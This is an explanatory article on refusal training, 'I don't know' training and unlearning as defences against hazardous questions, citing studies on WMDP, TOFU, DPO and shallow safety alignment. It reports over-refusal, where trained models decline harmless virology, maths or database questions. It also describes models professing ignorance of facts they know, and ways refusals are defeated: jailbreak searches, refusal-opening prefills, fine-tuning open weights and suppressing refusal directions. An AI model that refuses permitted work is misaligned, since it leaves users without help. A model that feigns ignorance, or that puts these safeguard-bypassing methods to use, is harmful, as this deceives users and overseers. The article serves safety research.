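# Refusal training and "I don't know" training as defences against hazardous questions

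## What refusal training and "I don't know" training are meant to do

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text, some of which could help a person cause serious harm, for instance with a pathogen or a cyberattack. A *hazardous question* is one whose correct answer could give that kind of help. Developers have two related ways of training a model not to answer such questions. In *refusal training*, they pair each hazardous question with a refusal and train the model to reproduce it. In *"I don't know" training*, the target answer is a statement of ignorance, even if the model knows the answer. Both methods act on what the model outputs, and much of the research is about whether they also change what it knows.

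A harmless question can stand in for the dangerous ones. *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models* (Ishibashi and Shimodaira, 2023) uses "Who wrote the poem 'If'?" Here we can treat the answer, Rudyard Kipling, as a secret worth protecting.

### How a model comes to answer questions

The developer first pretrains the model on a huge amount of text, training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, mention all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. Nobody chooses the individual facts the model learns. If enough pages put "If" near "Kipling", the model gets good at predicting that continuation, and it learns virology the same way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting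 a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so a pretrained model is not yet an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning narrows that difference with worked examples. People write the answers they want, and training raises the probability of those exact words given the question. The calculation is the same as in pretraining but uses far less text. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on about 13,000 prompts. Refusal training is supervised fine-tuning in which the worked answer is "I can't help with that". The words "Rudyard Kipling" don't appear in the calculation, so their probability falls only because the refusal's probability rises. The procedure doesn't require the model to lose the link between poem and poet.

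Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of single example answers. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank several outputs for the same prompt, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then tuned the language model to score well on the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of answers directly, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the Kipling case, the preferred answer is "I don't know" and the rejected one is "Rudyard Kipling". Unlike training on single example answers, this method uses the protected answer in training and pushes the model away from it.

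### Declining, professing ignorance, and not knowing

A model that fails to name Kipling may be refusing openly. If it says "I won't answer that", the user can tell that an answer may exist and that the model is withholding it. The model may instead claim not to know, and then the user can't tell whether it is withholding an answer or doesn't have one, which raises a question of honesty as well as security. Or it may no longer have the knowledge, which is the aim of training called *unlearning*. The Center for AI Safety's page *The WMDP Benchmark* distinguishes unlearning, which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge, from ordinary safeguards, which teach a model to suppress that knowledge or refuse to share it.

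A model that lacks a piece of knowledge often makes up an answer instead of saying "I don't know". *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on questions about invented authors whose details it had never seen. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed 74% of the model's answers as hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions. For example, when asked what one author's parents did for a living, the model described a renowned makeup artist and a dedicated research scientist, but the correct answer was a civil engineer and an unemployed mother. The researchers had fine-tuned this model on questions that always came with answers, which encouraged it to make something up, and a model trained differently might say "I don't know" more often. Still, an answer of "I don't know" is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone, because the model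 may only have been trained to produce the phrase.

### Where the two practices came from

Refusals grew out of the safety tuning of chat models, which was meant to make assistants both helpful and harmless but produced more refusals than developers wanted. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable query it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. It did this because the crowdworkers who rated its answers had rewarded evasiveness. Anthropic then trained an assistant that still turns down unethical requests but engages with the user and explains why. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues described refusal training as the primary safeguard against malicious use.

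"I don't know" targets, by contrast, came from work on privacy. If a model has memorised somebody's home address, that person may want it removed, but retraining the model from scratch without the offending page is very expensive. Early unlearning methods made the true answer less likely without specifying what the model should say instead. Ishibashi and Shimodaira objected that the model might then replace 1234 Oak Street with 9876 Main Street, protecting one household but exposing another. They instead fine-tuned the model to give a fixed harmless phrase, and found that "I don't know" worked better than alternatives such as "I cannot provide an answer".

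The idea became a standard baseline through *TOFU*, the "Task of Fictitious Unlearning". Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers each, and fine-tuned models until they could answer most of the questions. The task was then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (the *forget set*) while remembering the others (the *retain set*). One of their four methods replaced the answers to the forget questions with any of 100 variants of "I do not know the answer" and trained the model on these together with ordinary retain questions. They called this method preference optimisation, which is a little confusing because they used supervised fine-tuning after finding DPO unstable.

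Because the authors in TOFU are invented, the researchers could train a second model on the retain set alone and check whether the "unlearned" model behaved like it. None of the four methods produced a match. A statistical test could still distinguish the two models when there were only 2 authors to forget, and the models that came close on larger forget sets had become unusable. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field, so its ways of measuring unlearning have lasted.

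Refusal training and "I don't know" training transfer only partly from fictitious authors to hazardous knowledge. A fictitious author's birthplace appears in one small dataset, and hardly anything else depends on it. There is no sharp line between dangerous and ordinary virology, the relevant facts are scattered across the training text, and nobody has an otherwise identical model trained without them.

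### WMDP and MMLU

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues assembled 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (The first release had 4,157, a figure that still appears.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The dataset cost over $200,000 to build. WMDP is a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. The writers instead covered precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and removed whatever reviewers flagged as sensitive.

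Li and colleagues tested one model, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both times, its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones, though the test covered only one model and one unlearning method.

*Hazardous accuracy* is the share of WMDP questions that a model gets right. With four options, blind guessing gets a quarter of them, so 25% is the floor and a model at 25% has shown no knowledge at all. Scores just above the floor mean less than they seem to. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

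accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

Zephyr-7B, a small open model in the WMDP experiments, scored 63.7% on the four-option biology questions. This suggests it could answer about 52% of them without guessing, assuming it guessed at random on the rest. A score of 31.2% would correspond to about 8%. These estimates are rough because real models can also rule out wrong options without having the right answer. The test program picks whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, so it records a choice even from a model that would have declined if replying in prose.

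A model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. A model with a high score is "not necessarily unsafe", according to the benchmark's makers, since it may be unable to reason from separate facts to the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. WMDP is therefore a fair test of whether training has removed that knowledge, but a poor test of how dangerous a model is overall.

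The usual companion test for general ability is MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has 15,908 questions over 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question again has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Non-specialists recruited online got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% at the time, and GPT-4 scored 83.4% in the WMDP experiments. MMLU is no longer a good measure of how capable a strong model is, but comparing scores before and after the training can still show whether the training has damaged general ability. The average can hide damage in subjects close to the hazardous material, however, because these are only a few of the 57.

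### Two methods for comparison

Experiments on training models to decline questions often include methods that don't specify what the model should answer. One is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues released with WMDP. It trains the model so that hazardous text produces large, meaningless activations (the numbers passed between the model's layers) in an early layer, which leaves later layers with little usable information. A second part of the training objective keeps the activations on harmless text near their old values. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% and MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 57.1%.

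Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced negative preference optimisation (NPO) in *Negative Preference Optimization*. NPO is DPO without the preferred answer. It trains the model to make the unwanted answer less likely than it was in the original model, but does not specify what should replace it. The training effect weakens as the answer becomes improbable. This is meant to keep the model from collapsing into gibberish, which tends to happen with the cruder method of reversing the training.

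### Three tests of success

Declining to answer is the easiest behaviour to check and to achieve. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" would always pass this check, but *Constitutional AI* notes that such an assistant would be harmless and completely useless.

Maini and colleagues ask how anyone would know whether a model still has information about a person if it always abstains when asked about them. The model's response is the same in either case, so researchers have to test for the knowledge indirectly, by forcing a choice between options, reading the model's internal activations, or seeing how readily a little further training brings the answers back.

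The model should stay useful after training. This depends partly on its general ability, usually measured with MMLU, and partly on avoiding *over-refusal*, which means declining harmless questions because they resemble hazardous ones. Over-refusal can occur even in a toy experiment. Ishibashi and Shimodaira trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to answer "I don't know" to questions about a handful of chosen answers. When they left ordinary questions out of the training, accuracy on the protected material fell from 74.0% to 1.4%, but accuracy on the rest of the quiz also fell, from 49.9% to 11.8%. When they included ordinary questions, accuracy was 7.0% on the protected material and 49.8% on the rest.

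A method can do well on one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that a model is "safe" deserves some suspicion if it rests on a single score.

### Three people to defend against

How much the retrieval test matters depends on who is asking. An ordinary user types the question, reads the reply and moves on, so a reliable refusal is enough, even if the model has learned the answer. Ordinary users are also the ones harmed by over-refusal, since most people who ask about viruses are students, nurses or curious people.

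A persistent user who can only send prompts can keep rephrasing the question, ask follow-up questions, or use a *jailbreak*, an input designed to make the model give an answer it was trained to withhold. It then matters whether the model is withholding the answer or lacks it. Li and colleagues took two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, that the open model Yi-34B refused to answer, and ran an automated search for jailbreaks. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original model, but had produced only gibberish on the same model after RMU when they stopped it at 2,500 steps. Two questions are very few, but the result is what one would expect if the original model was withholding knowledge and the altered model had much less it could access.

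The hardest person to stop is someone who holds the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, or who can fine-tune it through the developer's service. This user can train the model further, including to stop refusing. A company that keeps its weights private could respond by applying unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before serving it. This is not possible once the weights are public. When Li and colleagues applied the unlearning method RMU to Mistral-7B, another open model, and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, its accuracy on hazardous questions recovered.

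## Writing the declining answers and fine-tuning on them

Refusal training needs hazardous questions, answers that decline them, and ordinary questions with real answers. In recent experiments, language models write much of this text. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) describe one such procedure in *Mark, Don't Erase* in enough detail to follow. They compare plain refusal training with their own, more elaborate method, using the same material for both.

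### Building the forget set and the retain set

Lee and colleagues had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology "forget corpus". Because a corpus like this also contains a good deal of ordinary medicine, they gave each question a hazard score, which compares its wording with two groups of sentences, one about manipulating organisms in the laboratory and the other about patients and public health. They kept questions that leaned far enough towards the first group. The researchers acknowledge that this filter is crude, since it relies on keywords and a general-purpose measure of similarity.

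They then paired 500 of the questions with refusals. The retain set had 7,089 examples with real answers: 3,000 general conversations, 1,089 commonsense questions and 3,000 grade-school science questions. None of these is close in topic to harmless virology. When they repeated the work for cybersecurity, they added 2,979 harmless security questions, because everyday security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise refuse harmless questions.

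In the Kipling example, the forget set would pair "Who wrote the poem 'If'?" with the answer "I can't help with that". A distant retain question might be "What is the capital of Peru?" and a near one "Who wrote 'Ozymandias'?", each with its true answer. The near question is more useful because it trains the model to keep answering other questions about who wrote a poem.

### The loss

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a question *x* and a declining answer *y*, the loss is

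loss = −log p(*y* | *x*)

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

−log p(*y* | *x*) = −log p(*y*₁ | *x*) − log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − …

"I don't know" training uses the same formula with different target text. In the version that Yuan and colleagues set out, the program draws a template at random from a list of 100 for each forget question, and the loss is the average over questions and templates:

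L(forget) = average of −log p(template | forget question)

The retain set has its own term, the average of −log p(real answer | retain question). Some developers instead penalise the model for moving away from its original predictions on those questions. Either way they add the two terms together, often with a weight α between 0 and 1:

total loss = α · L(forget) + (1 − α) · L(retain)

A larger α puts more emphasis on declining.

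### A worked example

Suppose the declining answer is 11 tokens long. Before training, the model gives the first token a probability of only 0.02, because it would normally start answering. The rest is easy to predict once the refusal has begun, so suppose each of the ten later tokens has a probability of 0.95. The first token contributes −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the loss. Each later token contributes about 0.05 nats, or 0.5 for all ten. The first token therefore accounts for 88% of the total loss of about 4.4 nats.

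If training raised the first token's probability to 0.9 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall from 4.4 to about 0.6. The gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, is slightly less concentrated on the first token than the loss is. The push on a target token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. That difference is 0.98 for the first token and 0.05 for each of the others, so the first token still receives about two-thirds of the total push.

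Suppose the original model opens its reply with "The author is" with probability 0.9, then continues with the protected answer, "Rudyard Kipling", with probability 0.9. It gives the full answer 81% of the time. If training cuts the probability of that opening to 0.001, the model gives the full answer less than 0.1% of the time. But the probability of "Rudyard Kipling" after "The author is" could still be 0.9. In that case, training would have changed how the model starts its reply without weakening the link between poem and poet.

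### Evidence that the training reaches only the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in real models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and called it shallow safety alignment. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. That figure fell to 2.1% when they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", so a refusal opening was almost enough by itself to make a model without safety training look safe.

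They also compared the chat model's and the base model's predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. This is good evidence of a shallow change, but it doesn't isolate the effect of refusal examples, because the chat model had gone through preference tuning as well as supervised training. The requests were also for harmful help in general, not for specific hazardous facts.

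Yuan and colleagues found that "I don't know" training on TOFU, a task about invented authors, had little effect on the probability of the original answers, even as the model's replies turned into "I don't know". Their measure averages the probabilities of the tokens in the correct answer, scoring each token with the correct earlier tokens already in place. If training suppressed only the first token of a 20-token answer, this average could fall by at most 0.05. Their result is therefore what one would expect if training changed only the opening of the answer.

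Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that training stops there because a language model tends to continue whatever it has begun. They prove that if the base model already gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the later tokens' contribution to the gradient is at most of the order of √ε. With a small enough learning rate, this stays true over many training steps. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

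The worked example's assumption is stronger than the measurements support. On 256 harmful requests with written refusals, the base models' probability for the next token rose steeply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that probability, ten later tokens would contribute about 6.9 nats, more than the first token in the worked example. The example therefore fits a short stock phrase better than a long refusal in free prose.

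I don't think this rescues the knowledge-removal reading, though, because those extra nats teach the model how to word a refusal.

No example in the forget set begins with part of the real answer, so the loss never directly corrects what the model would say after such a beginning. Qi and colleagues make the related point that people who write training examples don't naturally start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. Another explanation, from *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), is that early tokens receive larger gradients anyway because every later prediction depends on them.

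A model can refuse questions it is still able to answer. Lee and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family to refuse hazardous biology questions, but to answer the same questions whenever a special marker came before the reply. Without the marker, it refused 86.3% of them and got 10.1% right. With the marker, it got 80.4% right, about the same as the original model's 79.2%. Because they deliberately trained the model to keep the knowledge, this result doesn't show how much survives plain refusal training, but it does show that a high refusal rate can't be taken as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge.

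### Training deeper into the reply

Qi and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training on what they call safety recovery examples, in which the refusal comes after a fragment of the unwanted answer. A Kipling version would be "The author is Rud… I can't help with that." Such text is incoherent, so neither human writers nor models tend to produce it on their own. Qi and colleagues used 256 examples, placing the refusal at the start in half of the training draws and after a fragment of 1 to 100 tokens in the other half. They set α to 0.2 and used ordinary instructions, with the model's own original replies, as the retain set.

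After this training, the model remained different from the base model much further into harmful answers. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Lyu and colleagues later found that examples of this kind protect the beginning of a reply better than its middle, so they are a partial fix.

Other training recipes also change how far into the reply training has an effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting DPO's training data in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the first-token pattern as normal for safety-trained models. In its own design, the model assesses the request before replying, and the effect of training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision.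 The trained and untrained versions converge again once the reply is under way.

### How much retain data, and of what kind

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) used roughly 10% safety data, with 1,300 safety examples and 12,000 general ones. Lee and colleagues' 500 refusals make up about 7% of their refusal and retain examples combined. For plain refusal training, they chose the number of refusals by trial and error, testing between 250 and 2,000 and keeping the number that best balanced safety and usefulness.

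The content of the retain questions seems to matter more than their number. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. One run used a retain set of about 22,000 general instructions, and another used 248 harmless questions. GPT-4o had made these questions from the forget set by removing the harmful part of each request and keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally.

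| Share of requests refused | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless questions that look harmful | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The model trained with the general examples refused nearly every school maths problem, even though that retain set was about 90 times the size of the matched one. The model trained with the matched set did far better, but it complied with between 2% and 8% of harmful requests, depending on the test, compared with 0% to 1.4% for the other model. It also still refused more than half of the harmless questions that look harmful.

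Xue and colleagues also varied the weight α. With no retain term (α = 1), the model refused 100% of the harmless rewrites of its forget questions. With α = 0.2, it refused 71% of them and 45% of looser paraphrases. The model had learned to refuse in response to ordinary parts of each request, such as its topic and its way of asking for help, and it refused less often as the wording moved away from the training examples.

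The same spread appears in hazardous biology. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, plain refusal training cut a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 79.2% to 1.9%, but its average on a selection of MMLU subjects also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%. In one run it refused 97 of MMLU's 166 virology questions. The hazardous score could fall so far below the 25% expected from guessing only because the researchers scored the model's written replies and gave no credit for refusals. It therefore reflects how often the model declined, and a test that forced the model to pick a letter could give a very different result. The method was also unreliable. Three runs averaged 0.42 on a combined score for safety and usefulness, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

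### Question format

A model can learn to decline a format as well as a subject. If every multiple-choice question in training led to a refusal, the model could easily reduce its loss by declining all multiple-choice questions. Lee and colleagues' retain set included ordinary multiple-choice questions, which discourages this. For their open-ended tests, they rewrote both the refusal examples and the multiple-choice retain questions as open-ended questions, used five refusal templates, and trained the model again. With plain refusal training, the model then refused 94.7% of hazardous questions and 48.2% of virology questions. They retrained for each format, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals learned in one format carry over to the other. A developer would be wise to include both formats in training.

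Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to say "I don't know" to questions about 20 real people. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 63.8% to 62.5%, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed this drop. Several other unlearning methods did similar damage, and the researchers suspect that TriviaQA scores fell because the test's short questions and answers resemble those in the forget set.

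### What the refusal should contain

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into the stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason for declining. They fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones, varying only the form of the refusals. They then counted how often each model properly answered harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

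Llama-3.1-8B answered about 40% of these questions when the declining answers it was trained on put the stock statement before the reason. Moving the statement to the end raised this to 56%, and training on reasons alone raised it to 65%. In a separate comparison, the model answered 75% when the reasons named the requested activity and 63% when they referred vaguely to "such a request". Compliance with harmful requests stayed low throughout, though on one of the two tests it rose from 2% to 6% when the statement was missing. The same trend held with larger safety sets.

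The worked example suggests why this might help. With a stock opening, the model can reduce most of its loss by learning to produce that opening after any alarming word. A reason that mentions counterfeiting or burglary has to begin differently for different questions, so predicting it depends more on what the question is about. "I don't know" training can't easily use this remedy, because a claim of ignorance doesn't include a reason for declining.

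### Varied openings and the OLMo-2 study

Repetitive openings may also make refusals easier to remove by changing the model's internals. Earlier research found that a model's internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests along one main direction, and that suppressing this direction can stop the model refusing across many topics. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied whether the refusal examples used in training produce such a narrow signal in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

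The study measures narrowness with a quantity called stable rank. It is roughly the number of independent directions that share in a set of changes, and it equals 1 when every change points the same way. For the first tokens of the refusals in a training set, there is an exact formula:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first token)

If every refusal begins with "I", the stable rank is 1. With 40 refusals spread as evenly as possible over 16 different first tokens, the most common one appears three times, and the stable rank is 40/3, or about 13. By this measure, a list of 100 templates may be less varied than it looks, since the stable rank would be only 1.7 if 60 of them began with "I".

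The formula describes the training targets, but the changes that refusal training makes to the model's activations are much narrower and concentrated in a few directions. Across several sets of harmful prompts, Labunets found that these changes had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, which rose as the openings became more varied.

For the main experiment, Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions, paired them with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version. Some copies learn to refuse faster than others, so Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. An attack that suppresses the single main direction removed fewer refusals from the models with more varied openings. The largest drop in the refusal rate over the course of training was 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375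 with 16. On 40 questions, that would be 22 lost refusals with 8 openings and 15 with 16, which is a useful improvement but still leaves the model far from immune to the attack.

The study covers only one small model, trained on a few dozen English prompts. The mathematical analysis covers only the loss on the first token and only supervised training, so it may not carry over to DPO. Labunets tested only one kind of attack, which required access to the model's internals, and left out attacks that suppress several directions at once, which are the obvious response to a defence that spreads refusal over more of them. Varying the first words of the templates takes almost no effort, so a developer might as well do it, but the study gives no reason to think it removes any of the underlying knowledge.

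## Preference tuning with the declining answer as the preferred one

Preference tuning trains on both the hazardous answer and the declining one, so it can make the hazardous answer far less likely. It is less certain to make the model decline, because DPO, the most common method, only trains the model to make the declining answer more likely relative to the hazardous one.

### From a reward to a loss

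Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the older procedure that uses a reward model. That procedure maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference tuning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If *r* is the reward for answer *y*, the model that strikes the best balance is

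p(*y* | *x*) = p_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*/β) / Z

where Z is a constant for each question that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

*r* = β · Δ(*y*) + β · log Z, where Δ(*y*) = log p(*y* | *x*) − log p_ref(*y* | *x*)

Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since preference tuning began. Any tuned model therefore implies a reward for every answer, so training a separate reward model is unnecessary.

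The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The Z term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. DPO makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which here means minimising

loss = −log σ(β[Δ(declining) − Δ(hazardous)])

Nobody has to judge anything in this case, since the developer simply declares that declining wins every time.

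β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Call the whole quantity inside σ the margin. For the margin to reach 2.8, the gap between the two answers has to widen by 28 nats if β is 0.1, but by only 5.6 nats if β is 0.5. With a larger β, training is satisfied sooner and the model stays closer to the reference.

### A falling loss with a less likely refusal

At the start of training both Δs are zero, so the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and that, after some training, the declining answer has lost 2 nats and the hazardous answer has lost 30. Then

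margin = 0.1 × (−2 + 30) = 2.8

loss = −log σ(2.8) ≈ 0.06

The loss has fallen by more than 90%, but the declining answer is now only about 14% (e^(−2)) as likely as it was. The loss would be the same if the declining answer had gained 2 nats and the hazardous one had lost 26.

Most of the change should be in the hazardous answer's log-probability, because a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. The refusal in the earlier Kipling example started at −4.4 nats, so it could gain at most 4.4. That gain alone would lower the loss only to about 0.50. To bring the loss down to 0.06, the hazardous answer's log-probability has to fall by at least 23.6 nats.

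The training signal also weakens as the margin between the two answers grows. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived, the update to both answers is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.057 at a margin of 2.8. By then training has nearly stopped, whether or not the model declines.

A 30-nat fall also does not mean that the model has lost the fact. As with refusal training, nearly all of the change could come in the opening words, because the downward push on "Kipling" starts close to zero if the model gives it a probability close to 1 after "Rudyard".

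### Where the lost probability goes

In the earlier example, the model answered "The author is Rudyard Kipling" 81% of the time and gave the refusal about 1.2% of the time. After their log-probabilities fall by 30 and 2 nats respectively, the two answers together have a probability of less than 0.2%. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, the roughly 82 percentage points they lost have gone to answers outside the training pair. Some of these would be fine, such as a refusal in different words. Others would be a wrong poet, gibberish, or "It's by Kipling", which still reveals the secret.

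Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured a similar case in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, training Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. The log-probability of the preferred replies fell by 11.9 nats, making them roughly 150,000 times less likely, and that of the rejected replies fell by 26.35. The model's single most likely output gained 5.85 nats, while the rest of the distribution lost 24.76. This is consistent with a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), which shows that when DPO takes probability from a rejected answer without giving enough of it to the preferred one, that probability can shift to other outputs, especially those that were already likely.

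For a hazardous question, a model trained to reject one wording of the correct answer may still give that answer in another wording, because other wordings were probably the most likely alternatives before training. A developer can reduce this risk by including several wordings among the rejected answers, but cannot list them all.

The probabilities of both answers have fallen in more than one experiment. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites more than ten papers on this effect and describes DPO as tending to reduce both probabilities to zero.

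### When training to refuse produced fewer refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name *likelihood displacement* to the fall in the preferred answer's probability. They call it benign if the probability shifts to an equally good answer and catastrophic if it shifts to a much worse one.

The first experiment used a single prompt and one-token answers. OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, while "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The paper attributes this to the geometry of the last layer, which scores each possible next token by comparing the model's internal state with a vector for that token. DPO moves the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes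 much of what their vectors share, and what remains may suit "Yes" better than "No".

Their larger experiment was meant to make models refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they had the model write two replies and marked a refusal as better than a compliant reply. If both replies refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Google's Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. These are rates on the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training included nothing to preserve helpfulness, so a trade-off with that goal doesn't explain the drops.

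The result carries over only partly to hazardous questions. The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, and much of the training resembled training on "No" against "Never". "I don't know" and a correct answer about a pathogen differ much more. When Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labelled replies from a varied set of models, the preferred replies became more likely and the refusal rate didn't collapse.

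Hazardous pairs could still be prone to displacement because the rejected reply, a full technical answer, is longer than the preferred "I don't know". Razin and colleagues found that in the pairs most prone to displacement, the rejected reply was often longer than the preferred one.

Two multilingual studies offer some evidence on other mixtures of pairs. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) first fine-tuned models on refusals and helpful answers, then applied DPO. In the DPO data, they marked refusals as preferred over harmful replies for harmful prompts, and helpful replies as preferred over refusals for harmless prompts.

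| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after DPO | Harmless prompts refused, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

Three models refused a little less and one refused more, which is nothing like the collapse in the 2024 experiment. The decreases may not come from displacement, since half of the pairs taught the models not to refuse. However, DPO's results could vary widely between runs. With a different construction of the harmless pairs, two runs of Llama that differed in the order of the data file refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts. Zbib and colleagues didn't control the order in which training used the examples, so they don't attribute the difference to the ordering itself.

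Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, compared supervised training alone with supervised training followed by DPO in Hausa, a West African language. On their smaller, human-corrected dataset, DPO cut refusals of harmless prompts from 40.5% to 11%, but the score for the refusals' language quality fell from 0.24 to 0.02 out of 1. They conclude that supervised training teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when. However, the original model refused 9.6% of harmless prompts and scored 0.02 for quality, so DPO may mostly have undone the supervised training. Adding 7,000 machine-translated pairs to the DPO stage made almost no difference, which the researchers attribute to both replies in those pairs being safe.

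Preference tuning for another purpose can weaken refusals too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on general chat preferences lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by about 9 percentage points from its level after supervised training. A developer who teaches a model to decline and then tunes it for chat quality should measure its refusal rate again.

### Changing the pairs or changing the loss

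Razin and colleagues addressed this by removing the troublesome pairs. They computed a CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity) for each pair by adding up the model's internal activations over each reply, measuring how much the two sums overlap, and subtracting the preferred reply's overlap with itself. A high score means the model represents the two replies similarly. They adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised term for the preferred reply also prevented the drop, but filtering the data raised refusals more. Filtering stopped working once they kept much more than 15% of the pairs.

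For pairs of "I don't know" and a hazardous answer, this kind of filter would probably remove less. It could still catch mistakes, such as pairs where the model that was supposed to write the hazardous answer refused instead.

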